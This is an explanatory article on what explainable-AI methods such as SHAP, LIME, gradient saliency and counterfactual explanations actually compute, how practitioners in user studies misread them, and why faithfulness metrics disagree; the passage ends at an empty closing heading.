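# What practitioners expect of AI explanation methods and what the methods guarantee

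## What explanation methods compute

Explanation methods in machine learning take a trained model, usually together with one input, and produce a human-readable account of the model's output. For example, if a bank's model rejects a loan application, an explanation method might list the applicant's features with a number beside each, including a large negative number beside "account balance". The field that develops these methods is called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning. Practitioners, the people who build, check, deploy or audit models for work, use the results to look for errors in a model and to justify its decisions to others. Both uses depend on what practitioners take the numbers to mean. An expectation gap is a difference between what a user thinks an explanation guarantees and what it does guarantee, and finding one requires knowing what the method calculates.

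A trained model is a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a number f(x), such as a predicted price or a probability of default. The d entries of x are features, such as age, income or the brightness of a pixel. Comparing f(x) with a threshold gives a yes-or-no answer.

Some models are simple enough to be their own explanation. A person can work out a prediction by hand from a linear model with five weights or a short list of if-then rules. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, write E(f) for the explanation of a model f and treat models that are readable by design as the case E(f) = f. A neural network with millions of weights cannot be read this way. Post-hoc (after-the-fact) methods leave the complicated model unchanged and compute a second, simpler object from it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting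 Model Predictions*, call this object an explanation model and define it as any interpretable approximation of the original. Unlike a model that is its own explanation, an approximation can be wrong about the original.

The most common post-hoc explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each feature i a number φᵢ for its share in one prediction. SHAP, LIME and gradient-based saliency all compute attributions, but in quite different ways. Counterfactual explanations instead return a second input.

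### SHAP

SHAP uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee treat the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

SHAP starts by estimating what the model would predict if only some of the features were known. A coalition S is a subset of the features treated as known, and a value function v assigns a number to every coalition. Most models can't handle missing feature values, so SHAP holds the features in S at their actual values, lets the others vary as they do in the data, and takes the average prediction as the value of S. The two ways of letting them vary, called interventional and conditional, agree when the features are independent. The value is the model's average prediction, called the baseline, when no features are known, and f(x) when all of them are.

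Next comes the marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S, which is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the amount by which the expected prediction moves when feature i joins. This amount can depend on which features are already there. SHAP therefore imagines the features arriving one at a time, records what each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

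Here N is the set of all d features and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features, i arrives first in a third of the orders and last in another third, and each of the other two features is the only one before i in a sixth of the orders.

The attraction of this formula is that Shapley proved it to be the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, restate them for features:

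- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline. This is the sum property.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every coalition receive equal attributions.
- Dummy: a feature that changes nothing in any coalition receives zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Only the Shapley value satisfies the dummy, symmetry, efficiency and additivity axioms, and the proof is short. Any value function is a weighted sum of simple games, in each of which some group T earns 1 when all its members are present and 0 otherwise. In each game, the dummy axiom gives players outside T nothing, and symmetry and efficiency force an equal split within T. By additivity, the weighted splits sum to the attributions for the original function. Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from slightly different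 conditions. One of these, which they call consistency, requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition.

The formula requires computing v for 2^d coalitions, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for an exact calculation at about 20 features. A faster exact algorithm exists for tree ensembles. For other models, the user generally gets an estimate from a sample of coalitions.

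### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) was published a year before SHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) starts from the observation that a function too complicated to describe as a whole may still be nearly linear close to one input. LIME's procedure has four steps.

1. Rewrite the input in terms a person can follow. For a text this is a row of ones and zeros for the presence or absence of each word, and for an image a row for patches of similar pixels.
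2. Switch off random selections of the words or patches, and run the model on each altered version.
3. Weight every altered version by its closeness to the original, with a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ a width that the user sets.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, allowing it at most K non-zero coefficients.

Those coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with medical knowledge. In a real test, LIME showed that a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host".

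Ribeiro and colleagues ask that an explanation be locally faithful, meaning that it matches the model's behaviour near the input, and they acknowledge that this is not always possible. If the model is strongly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The terms chosen in the first step can also rule one out. For example, a list of patches cannot explain a model that labels a photograph "retro" because the whole photograph is sepia. The sampling in the second step adds further variation, which Ribeiro and colleagues considered minor but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats as an uncertainty that users should not overlook.

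LIME and Shapley values both describe a prediction as a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. Lundberg and Lee showed that a LIME-style regression returns exact Shapley values if it drops the limit on complexity, runs over all coalitions, and replaces the closeness weights with specific weights that are largest for nearly empty and nearly full coalitions. LIME's own weights are chosen by judgement, and the coefficients they produce do not necessarily add up to the prediction.

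### Gradient-based saliency

The usual early choice for image models was the saliency map from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). If the score for the class "dog" were a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is nonlinear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. The method computes these derivatives in a single backward pass, takes their absolute values, keeps the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel, and displays the result as a picture. Bright pixels are those where a tiny change would move the score most.

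The maps tend to be bright where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues turned them into bounding boxes and entered a 2013 contest in locating objects. Their network had never been trained on object locations, and its error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. This is fairly good evidence that the derivatives tend to be large on the object, but it doesn't show how much the network's score depends on the bright region, because a derivative describes only the effect of very small changes.

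### Counterfactual explanations

The standard example of a counterfactual explanation comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*: an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the loan would have gone through at £45,000. Formally the method looks for an input x′ that lies as close as possible to x and receives a different score y′. It minimises

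$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where d is a distance and λ a penalty that the procedure raises until f(x′) is near enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes in all features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data. This favours answers that change few features.

The counterfactual that the method produces depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain squared distance produced a grade average of 8.4, which no student has. With the same model, the recommended distance left the grade average unchanged and raised the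 exam score to 34.9. Even with a sensible distance, there are usually several counterfactuals, and each covers only some of the facts on which the decision depends. The method also uses no causal model, so it changes one feature and holds the others fixed even if they would change too in reality.

### A case in which every expectation holds

An example model computes f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ from two features that are independent in the population and each have a mean of 1. The input to explain is (2, 0), and the prediction is 6.

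With neither feature known, the average prediction is 3 + 2 = 5, which is the baseline. If we first learn that x₁ = 2, the average prediction rises by 3 to 8, and learning that x₂ = 0 then lowers it by 2 to 6. If we learn x₂ first, it falls by 2 to 3, and learning x₁ then raises it by 3 to 6. Each feature contributes the same amount in either order, so the averaged attributions are +3 and −2, and 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. For any linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution is its weight times its signed distance from its mean.

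The other methods give consistent results. The derivatives are 3 and 2 at every input. A linear model fitted to the feature values of points near (2, 0) recovers the same 3 and 2, because every sampled point lies exactly on one plane. If approval requires a score of 7 and the two features vary equally, the nearest counterfactual raises x₁ by 1/3, and a larger increase would also get approval. SHAP's −2 for feature 2 is compatible with the derivative of +2, because SHAP compares x₂ = 0 with the average value of 1, while the derivative measures the effect of a small increase.

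People expect feature attributions to have four properties. Faithfulness means that an explanation accurately represents what the model does. Additivity means that the effects of changing single features add up to the effect of changing them together. Stability means that similar inputs, or repeated runs on the same input, receive similar explanations. Causality means that a feature with a large attribution influences the real outcome that the model predicts.

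In the example, the first three hold without qualification. The attributions come straight from the model's own weights, resetting both features to their means removes exactly their contributions of +3 and −2, and changing x₁ by 0.1 changes its attribution by 0.3. For causality, the formula is enough to show the model-level claim that x₁ affects the prediction. The world-level claim that x₁ affects the outcome needs an extra premise, that the world also produces the outcome by the rule 3x₁ + 2x₂.

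### Why a method can keep its axioms and still disappoint

The sum property only requires the attributions in the example to total 6 − 5 = 1, and a split of +1 and 0 does that as well as +3 and −2. Shapley's other axioms rule out +1 and 0, but only after someone has chosen the value function. If an analyst compares the input with (0, 0) instead of the population average, the baseline becomes 0 and the attributions become +6 and 0, which also satisfy all four axioms. The axioms therefore don't determine whether feature 2 counted against this person by 2 or not at all. That depends on the choice of baseline, which a bar chart of the results may well not show. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", but add that dependence on the baseline is not a defect as long as the analyst reports which baseline is in use.

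Even when the baseline is reported, the axioms guarantee very little about how the model behaves at neighbouring inputs. In a model with a single feature, income, the Shapley value of income is f(x) minus the average prediction. Every function with the same value at x and the same average therefore gives income the same attribution, whether the function is rising, falling, or jumping up and down at x. A user who sees +3 beside income and concludes that a little more income would raise the score is making an assumption about the shape of f. The assumption is natural, and true for many models, but the +3 provides no information about it.

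Saliency has the opposite weakness. It rightly always gives zero to a feature that the model ignores, and identical maps to two programs that compute the same function. But it measures only the slope at one point, so a feature that accounts for all of a change in the output can still get a score near zero. In Sarpong and Commey's example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, nearly its whole range, while the slope at x = 1 is 0.034.

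Counterfactual explanations can mislead people who act on them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old loan applicant with $4,000 in the bank who learns that a balance of $14,000 would have secured the loan. She plans to save for two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also secure it and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. The definition of a counterfactual guarantees neither assumption, and if the model's decision boundary is irregular, both can be false even though the explanation is formally correct.

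Each method in these cases computed exactly what it defines, so one could say the fault lies with the reader. That may be a sufficient answer for an expert who chose the value function, but it is a poor one for the applicant. As Günther and colleagues point out, she cannot tell from the explanation which kind of model the bank has.

### One name for several properties

Inconsistent terminology makes the gap harder to see. Subhash and colleagues collected the mathematical definitions of explanation properties from the machine-learning literature and found that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. The same property is called robustness in one paper, stability in another and even fidelity in a third. "Completeness" usually means the sum property, also called efficiency, local accuracy and summation-to-delta, but in work on concept-based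 explanations it has meant that a set of concepts includes everything the model needs. "Sensitivity" can mean the desirable axiom that a feature must receive a non-zero attribution if changing it alone changes the prediction. It can also mean the amount by which an explanation shifts when the input shifts slightly, which users generally want to be small.

Subhash and colleagues sort nearly all the definitions into four groups: robustness, faithfulness, complexity (the effort of reading an explanation) and homogeneity (whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people). This grouping helps with research papers but is less useful to a practitioner who comes across Shapley's axioms by name. The additivity axiom is about adding value functions, as when a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, and it holds even for a model whose features interact heavily. Consistency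 compares two models at one input, so it does not guarantee similar explanations for two similar customers. Local accuracy means that an explanation's numbers add up to the model's output at the input being explained, but the explanation can still be badly wrong about a nearby input.

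## What studies of data scientists have found

People can misuse a correctly computed explanation in at least three ways. They may hold a false belief about it, for example by reading a SHAP value as a slope. They may use the number without any belief about what it measures. Or they may understand the number, see that it points to a fault in the model, and approve the model anyway. A warning might correct a false belief and a tutorial might supply a missing one, but neither would do much for someone who understands the explanation and doesn't act on it. The main studies of data scientists contain examples of all three errors, though none was designed to distinguish between them.

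### Problems planted in the data

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues reported a three-stage study. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work. They planted the same kinds of problems in a dataset and watched eleven others work with it, then surveyed 197 people to see whether the patterns held more widely.

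The eleven participants worked with US census data from 1994 and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had changed the ages of 10% of the people above that line to 38, the average, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. The model therefore predicted high incomes at 38, and a plot of age against its contribution to the prediction had a spike there. Each participant received the data, a trained model, a printed tutorial and one tool. Five used SHAP on a model built from decision trees. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds together functions of one feature each, so plots of the functions show the model itself. The researchers scored leniently, counting any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a wish for more tests, as finding the problem.

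Baghele (2021) repeated the sessions with ten data scientists at the bank ING for a master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*. Baghele used credit data instead of census data and planted the spike in the feature for the average age of a customer's credit accounts.

| Problem | Kaur and colleagues, found by | Baghele, found by |
|---|---|---|
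| Missing values replaced with the average | 4 of 11 | 9 of 10 |
| One category entered under three names | 1 of 11 | 1 of 10 |
| Two features with the same information | 3 of 11 | 2 of 10 |
| A numerical feature cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 | 1 of 10 |
| Data too old for present use | 10 of 11 | not included |
| Too few errors shown to guide improvements | 8 of 11 | 4 of 10 |

The last two problems hardly require an explanation tool, since anyone can doubt that a model trained on data from 1994 will work today, or that 20 misclassified people are enough to show how to improve it. The plots could help reveal the other four problems, and participants in the 2020 study made 11 of a possible 44 detections of these. Even so, their average confidence that they understood the plots was 5.6 out of 7.

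One participant who accepted the spike, using the GAM, noticed that age 38 had the largest positive effect and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This person read the plot correctly but wrongly assumed that a clear pattern must be a sensible one. Another participant who accepted the spike compared average ages in the data, found that the result agreed with SHAP, and concluded that nothing was wrong. This kind of check is reasonable, but it used the same altered data as the model, so the agreement could not show whether the data were right.

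Nine of ten people noticed the spike at ING, which is the best result for the tools in either study. One GAM user asked why the jump occurred and called it interesting, but then gave the top rating to both their own understanding and the reasonableness of the explanation. Baghele calls this disuse and found it in five of the ten, while three relied too heavily on a plot. The five seem to have formed a correct belief but not acted on it. However, the sessions lasted only about an hour, and Baghele gave credit to anyone who said they would investigate further. Some of the others might have followed up their doubts in a real project.

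The ING group was also more cautious. They rated their likelihood of deploying the model at 2.85 out of 7 on average, and none of them cited the popularity of SHAP or GAMs as a reason to trust the tools, whereas several people had in 2020. But they were no better at finding the duplicated category, the repeated feature or the arbitrary ranges. Their success with the spike may be partly due to experience, as they had worked with machine learning for almost five years on average, or to how visible the spike was.

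Neither study included people who worked without a tool, so the counts cannot show whether the tools helped or harmed. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, made this comparison in a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners. Those with access to interpretability tools spent a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The proposed reason is bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. If this is right, a neat plot does harm because people stop looking too early, and better knowledge of Shapley values would only partly solve the problem.

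### What people think the numbers are

The 2020 survey measured more directly what people believed. Its 197 respondents all had some experience of machine learning. They saw the same data and models as the eleven, again with either SHAP or a GAM, and had to explain in their own words what each plot's axes represented. One axis always showed a score, such as the SHAP value.

Very few respondents could say what the SHAP value was. For plots that explain one prediction, 5.6% described it accurately and another 16.4% gave a correct but incomplete answer. For plots of overall feature importance, both figures were 1.9%. Another 23.4% for single predictions and 48.2% for overall importance only repeated the axis title, such as "SHAP value". These respondents probably had no further belief about what it meant, although a few may have known more than they wrote. About half the respondents were wrong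 about each type of plot, often mistaking the SHAP value for the model's prediction or the true label. This mistake has practical consequences, because a feature can have a negative SHAP value even when the prediction is high.

Some respondents also expected too much of the tools as a whole. For example, they had in mind using them to check automatically for unfair outcomes, which no interpretability tool offered. This kind of mistake is not universal. When Baghele gave participants at ING a list of eleven possible capabilities, six of them real, the six they chose most often were the real ones.

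Kaur and colleagues showed about half of the survey's respondents manipulated plots, in which the feature names had been rearranged so that the features that mattered least appeared to matter most. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they had used the GAM. But they were not detectably less willing to deploy it, and they did not voice more suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. Across all conditions, about two thirds of respondents rated the model as more ready to deploy than not. One person who saw manipulated SHAP plots wrote that education, marriage and race pointed to a high income in a way that made "actual sense".

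This is fairly good evidence that people can have a justified doubt and not act on it, but it would be stronger if the rating had been a real decision. The manipulation also changed only the labels on the plots, not the model, so respondents who ignored the plots and relied on the model's accuracy had a defensible reason to give the same rating. Some did reason this way, though others relied on intuition.

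In the survey, people who were more confident that they understood the plots also tended to answer more questions about them correctly (a correlation of 0.49). Respondents with more experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. The analyses of experience were exploratory, though, and the links between experience and doubt were weak (the correlation between experience and confidence in the explanations was −0.17). Individuals also varied a great deal. One respondent with two months of experience worried about the spike in age, while another with four years saw no warning signs in a set of scrambled plots.

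### Using a method without knowing how it works

In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) held half-hour interviews with 26 people who regularly used explanations. Fourteen were doctors who also did research and used explanations to study diagnostic models. The other twelve were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All of them had used methods like LIME and SHAP in their work, 16 of them for more than a year.

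They read explanations in much the same way. All 26 looked at the five to eight features with the largest attributions, 21 checked whether certain features counted for or against the prediction, and 19 compared features by sign, rank and size. But only 11 said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood the inner workings of any other method, including SHAP.

A doctor can use a blood test without knowing the chemistry, as long as she knows what the result measures and how often it is wrong. Data scientists could arguably use explanation methods the same way, but the interviewees lacked this information. Of the 26, 24 disliked not being able to tell how accurate an explanation was. One said, "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!", and described a constant worry about using a wrong explanation or ignoring a right one. These interviewees were in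 a better position than the survey respondents who mistook the score for the prediction, because they knew what they were missing and so had a reason to check.

The interviews do not show whether the same people also held false beliefs. For example, a typical question about signs was whether salary contributed positively to a loan approval. Some interviewees may have thought a positive sign meant that a higher salary would help, but Lakkaraju and colleagues did not test this.

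Despite their complaints, all 26 interviewees liked getting at least some understanding of deep learning models, and 21 liked seeing which features counted for and against a prediction. They most wanted a system they could question in ordinary conversation (25 interviewees) and for that system to report how accurate its explanations were (24).

Talking with colleagues already helps practitioners catch some misreadings of explanations. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and found that people in different roles often interpret a model together, comparing their understanding of it and building trust in one another as well as in the model. Four of the ten data scientists at ING wanted to ask colleagues on the business side whether an explanation made sense. Studies in which one person works alone in a notebook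 for an hour leave out these conversations, so they may overstate how often misreadings go uncorrected in practice. However, a colleague who knows the business can judge only whether it is plausible that a feature matters, not whether the model uses the feature in the way the explanation shows.

### Novices and experts

If missing knowledge were the main problem, experts should do clearly better than novices. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 experts and 11 novices, classified by an AI literacy test and an interview. Each participant had a SHAP tutorial and a set of SHAP plots while exploring data on Titanic passengers and a model that predicts who survived. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the plots and the model.

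The novices scored 80.9% on average and the experts 74.2%, which suggests that the experts had no large advantage. The scores do not show that novices understand SHAP better. The groups were small, with standard deviations of 16.4 and 17.3 points, and the 6.7-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points. Every participant was between 21 and 30, and half of the experts had less than a year and a half of job experience, so the result might be different for people with ten years in the field.

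Scores of 70 to 80% are compatible with the 2020 survey, in which hardly anyone could say what a SHAP value was, because the two studies tested different things. A person can pick out the longest bar, or see that a feature raises predictions, without knowing what the length of the bar measures. People seem to learn to read the plots fairly easily from a short tutorial, and the novices became more accurate with the more complicated plots within a single session.

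The groups differed more in how they used SHAP than in how well they scored. Novices studied every plot closely, went back to the plots before answering, and treated them as the truth about the data. This made them open to surprises but left them with nothing to check a misreading against. One novice remembered a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive, while another cited a plot as showing that women were. A simple count in the data would have shown that women survived at a much higher rate.

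Experts began with their own hypotheses, skimmed the plots, and often wrote code to check a result in another way. One expert could not tell whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope, and said that this prevented confident decisions. It is not a slope, and the expert was right to hold back without knowing this.

The experts were cautious but still formed false beliefs. Some SHAP plots showed signs that the model had overfitted to unusual passengers. Several experts concluded that SHAP was biased or unreliable and used it less. Only two recognised that the fault lay in the data or the model and that SHAP had helped to reveal it. People made the opposite mistake with the spike at age 38, when they accepted a fault in the data because a plot displayed it clearly. Naqvi and colleagues suggest that novices and experts could correct one another's errors by working together, but they did not test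 this, because all their sessions were individual.

### How people choose and check their methods

In all the sessions with planted problems, the researchers chose the tool. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) instead surveyed people about their own recent projects. Their paper, *Position*, argues that explainability research should put foundations before new methods. Its main results cover 34 of the 43 respondents, leaving out nine who had used only models that are readable by design and so had no post-hoc explanations to choose or check.

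The paper describes the respondents as researchers and practitioners, but according to its appendix, 70.6% worked in academia and 17.6% (six people) in industry. The survey gives no separate results for those six. It is therefore better evidence about people who know the research literature than about data scientists in companies. The respondents probably choose and check their methods more carefully than most.

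Even so, 52.9% said they had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1% because it was popular. Only 29.4% cited rigorous research and testing. Respondents could give more than one reason. Ease of use is a good reason to choose between two equally sound methods, but 44.1% of respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, so they had no way of knowing whether the methods were sound.

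Eight of the 34 respondents (23.5%) had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct. Five of the eight expected them to be correct because the explanations agreed with what they already thought. Their belief might have been true, but they had no good reason to hold it. The other three were unsure. Among respondents who did check, the most common method was to compare the explanations with expert knowledge. Of all respondents, 44.1% had done this, and only 35.3% had used a quantitative measure. Comparing with expert knowledge is better than not checking, but it has the same weakness as asking a colleague on the business side. If a model predicts illness from a hospital's code number but the explanation lists the patient's symptoms, a medical expert will approve of the explanation even though it is wrong.

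Nevertheless, 76.5% of respondents said the methods had helped significantly (44.1%) or moderately (32.4%), and only one person said they had not helped at all. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and that practitioners in the 2020 study were enthusiastic about tools they misunderstood.

These warnings are fair, but the result still has some value. An explanation can be useful without any guarantee if the user can confirm what it suggests by other means. For example, when LIME showed that a classifier of religious posts relied on words in the message headers, a developer could remove the headers and see whether accuracy fell. Debugging was a goal for 52.9% of the respondents, and many of them may have used explanations in this way. Enhancing trust was a goal for 58.8%, but an explanation that misrepresents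 the model can increase trust as effectively as an accurate one, so a report that it helped with this goal is not evidence that it was correct.

Practitioners who wanted to rely more on research would find it hard. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed, and its answers matched their own in 88% of a sample of 25. By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 11% included a study with human users. While 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model, only 11% formally defined interpretability or explainability.

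## Faithfulness and its conflicting tests

Most of the doctors and policy researchers whom Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed wanted to know how accurate an explanation was, meaning how faithful it was to the model. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure faithfulness. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, including faithfulness, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Two faithfulness tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, but a practitioner who sees a good score will probably conclude that the explanation is simply true of the model.

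People often doubt these scores because nobody has a correct explanation to compare with. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that having one would require knowing how the model reasons internally. *XAI-Units* (2025) adds that most measures therefore give only a rough idea of how one attribution method performs relative to others. But the tests conflict even when the model is simple enough to read in full, so not knowing how a model reasons can't be the whole problem.

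### Three tests

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three tests from the literature. All three use s(x), the model's score, such as a probability, for the class it predicted.

Two of the tests, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020, apply to an explanation that names a set R of important features. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls if the model sees only those features:

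$$\text{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls if the model sees everything except those features:

$$\text{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A faithful explanation should have a low sufficiency value, because the named features alone should support the prediction, and a high comprehensiveness value, because removing them should weaken the prediction. To apply either test to an attribution method such as SHAP, the tester takes the k features with the largest attributions as R.

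Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues (2019), uses the attributions themselves. The tester subtracts a random perturbation I from the input and compares the change in the score with the change that the attributions φ predict:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Lower infidelity is better. The formula treats each attribution as a slope, but SHAP values are not slopes. In the earlier example of the model 3x₁ + 2x₂ at the input (2, 0), the weights 3 and 2 have zero infidelity for every perturbation. SHAP's values of +3 and −2 are also correct, but treating them as slopes predicts that lowering x₂ by 1 will raise the score by 2. The score actually falls by 2, so the squared error is 16. The tester can avoid this error by rescaling the SHAP values first, but has to know that this is necessary.

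### The either-or example

Suppose a model outputs 1 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present and 0 if neither is. Both are present in the input, and an explanation names feature 1. Given only feature 1, the model still outputs 1, so the sufficiency value is 0, which is perfect. Given everything except feature 1, the model still outputs 1 because feature 2 is present, so the comprehensiveness value is also 0, which is the worst possible for this model.

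The scores swap if the model requires both features. Feature 1 alone then produces an output of 0, so the explanation "feature 1" has the worst sufficiency score. Deleting feature 1 also reduces the output to 0, so the explanation has a perfect comprehensiveness score.

An explanation that names both features gets perfect scores on both tests in either model, but the reader can't tell from it whether the model needs both features or only one of them. That is the main question for someone who plans to change one feature and wants to know what will happen.

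Infidelity gives a third answer, which depends on the perturbations the tester chooses. In the either-or model, deleting either feature alone doesn't change the output. If the tester tries only these two deletions, attributions of zero for both features get a perfect infidelity of 0, even though the model uses only those two features. The Shapley values, which are 1/2 for each feature when the baseline has neither, get a worse score of 1/4. If the tester also deletes both features together and weights the three deletions equally, the Shapley values score better than the zeros, 1/6 against 1/3.

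*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) shows the same difficulty in small rule-based models of product reviews. One model scores a film review by the first of these rules that applies: 0.9 if it contains "very good", 0.7 for "nice", 0.6 for "good", and 0 otherwise. A review that contains both "good" and "nice" gets 0.7. One correct explanation is that only "nice" matters, because the model never reaches the rule for "good". Another is that "good" matters too, because without "nice" the score would still be 0.6. The smallest set of words sufficient for the prediction is "nice" alone, while the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". Camburu and colleagues conclude that a prediction can have at least two correct feature-based explanations, and that showing both may help. Here the reader would learn that "nice"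 was enough for this prediction and that "good" still counts in general.

### Three explanations that each win one test

In the either-or example, a practitioner could run both sufficiency and comprehensiveness and choose the explanation that does well on each, but this is not always possible. Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features that outputs 20 when all are present. Deleting one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They scored three sets of attributions for the same prediction, with the two highest-ranked features as R.

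| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on a different test. The attributions in the top row match the four single deletions exactly, so their infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, so this explanation has the worst sufficiency of the three. The model is ordinary in that adding a feature never lowers its score.

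Faithfulness measures also disagree in ordinary use, not just in constructed examples. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) found that measures disagreed on tabular classification problems. Sarpong and Commey describe a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures correlated only weakly, and the method at the top of one ranking was often at the bottom of another. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two tests of language models' written explanations disagreed in about 48% of cases on one dataset. Sarpong and Commey sensibly recommend using several different measures and reporting where they disagree, but this helps only readers who know what each measure tests.

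### Unrealistic inputs, retraining and randomised models

Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity all require running the model on altered inputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. If a tester greys out part of a photograph and the score for "dog" falls, the missing pixels may have shown the dog, or the grey patch itself may have lowered the score. *GInX-Eval* (2023) applies this criticism to networks that classify graphs, such as molecules, where faithfulness is usually scored by removing parts of the graph or setting their weight to zero.

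One of the rule-based models of Camburu and colleagues shows how deleting words can distort an explanation. The model rates a beer's smell and assigns each opinion word in a review to the nearest aspect of the beer. In "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it therefore uses "peculiar". When the explanation method deletes "Tastes", smell is the only aspect left, so the model assigns "horrible" to it and the rating drops. As a result, "Tastes" has a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the value for "peculiar" (−0.13), although the model does not use the opinion about taste when it rates the full review.

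In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain), which deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model on the altered training images and measures the loss of accuracy. Because the new model has learned from images with missing pixels, the altered test images are no longer unfamiliar to it. Several popular saliency methods did no better than a random choice of pixels.

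However, ROAR tests an explanation on a different model from the one it explains. Suppose two features always have the same value and the original model uses only the first, so the correct explanation is "feature 1". After the tester deletes feature 1 and retrains, the new model can use feature 2 and lose no accuracy, so the correct explanation fails the test. ROAR is better evidence of which features hold information that the rest of the data doesn't repeat than of which features the original model uses. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their analysis because it changes the model as well as the input.

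In another early check, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the saliency maps. If a map hardly changes, it can't contain much information about what the network learned. Plain gradient maps changed, but those from guided backpropagation, a variant that produces cleaner pictures, stayed much the same. Such a map can look convincing because it traces the object's edges, which are in the image whatever the network has learned.

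This was a useful warning, but passing the check proves little, since a map of random noise also changes when the weights do. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative maps can score highly. They also found that a partly randomised network keeps some of its original pattern of activity, so even a correct map should change only partly. The check is best for exposing methods that almost completely ignore the model, and it can't rank the others.

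### What the tests have in common

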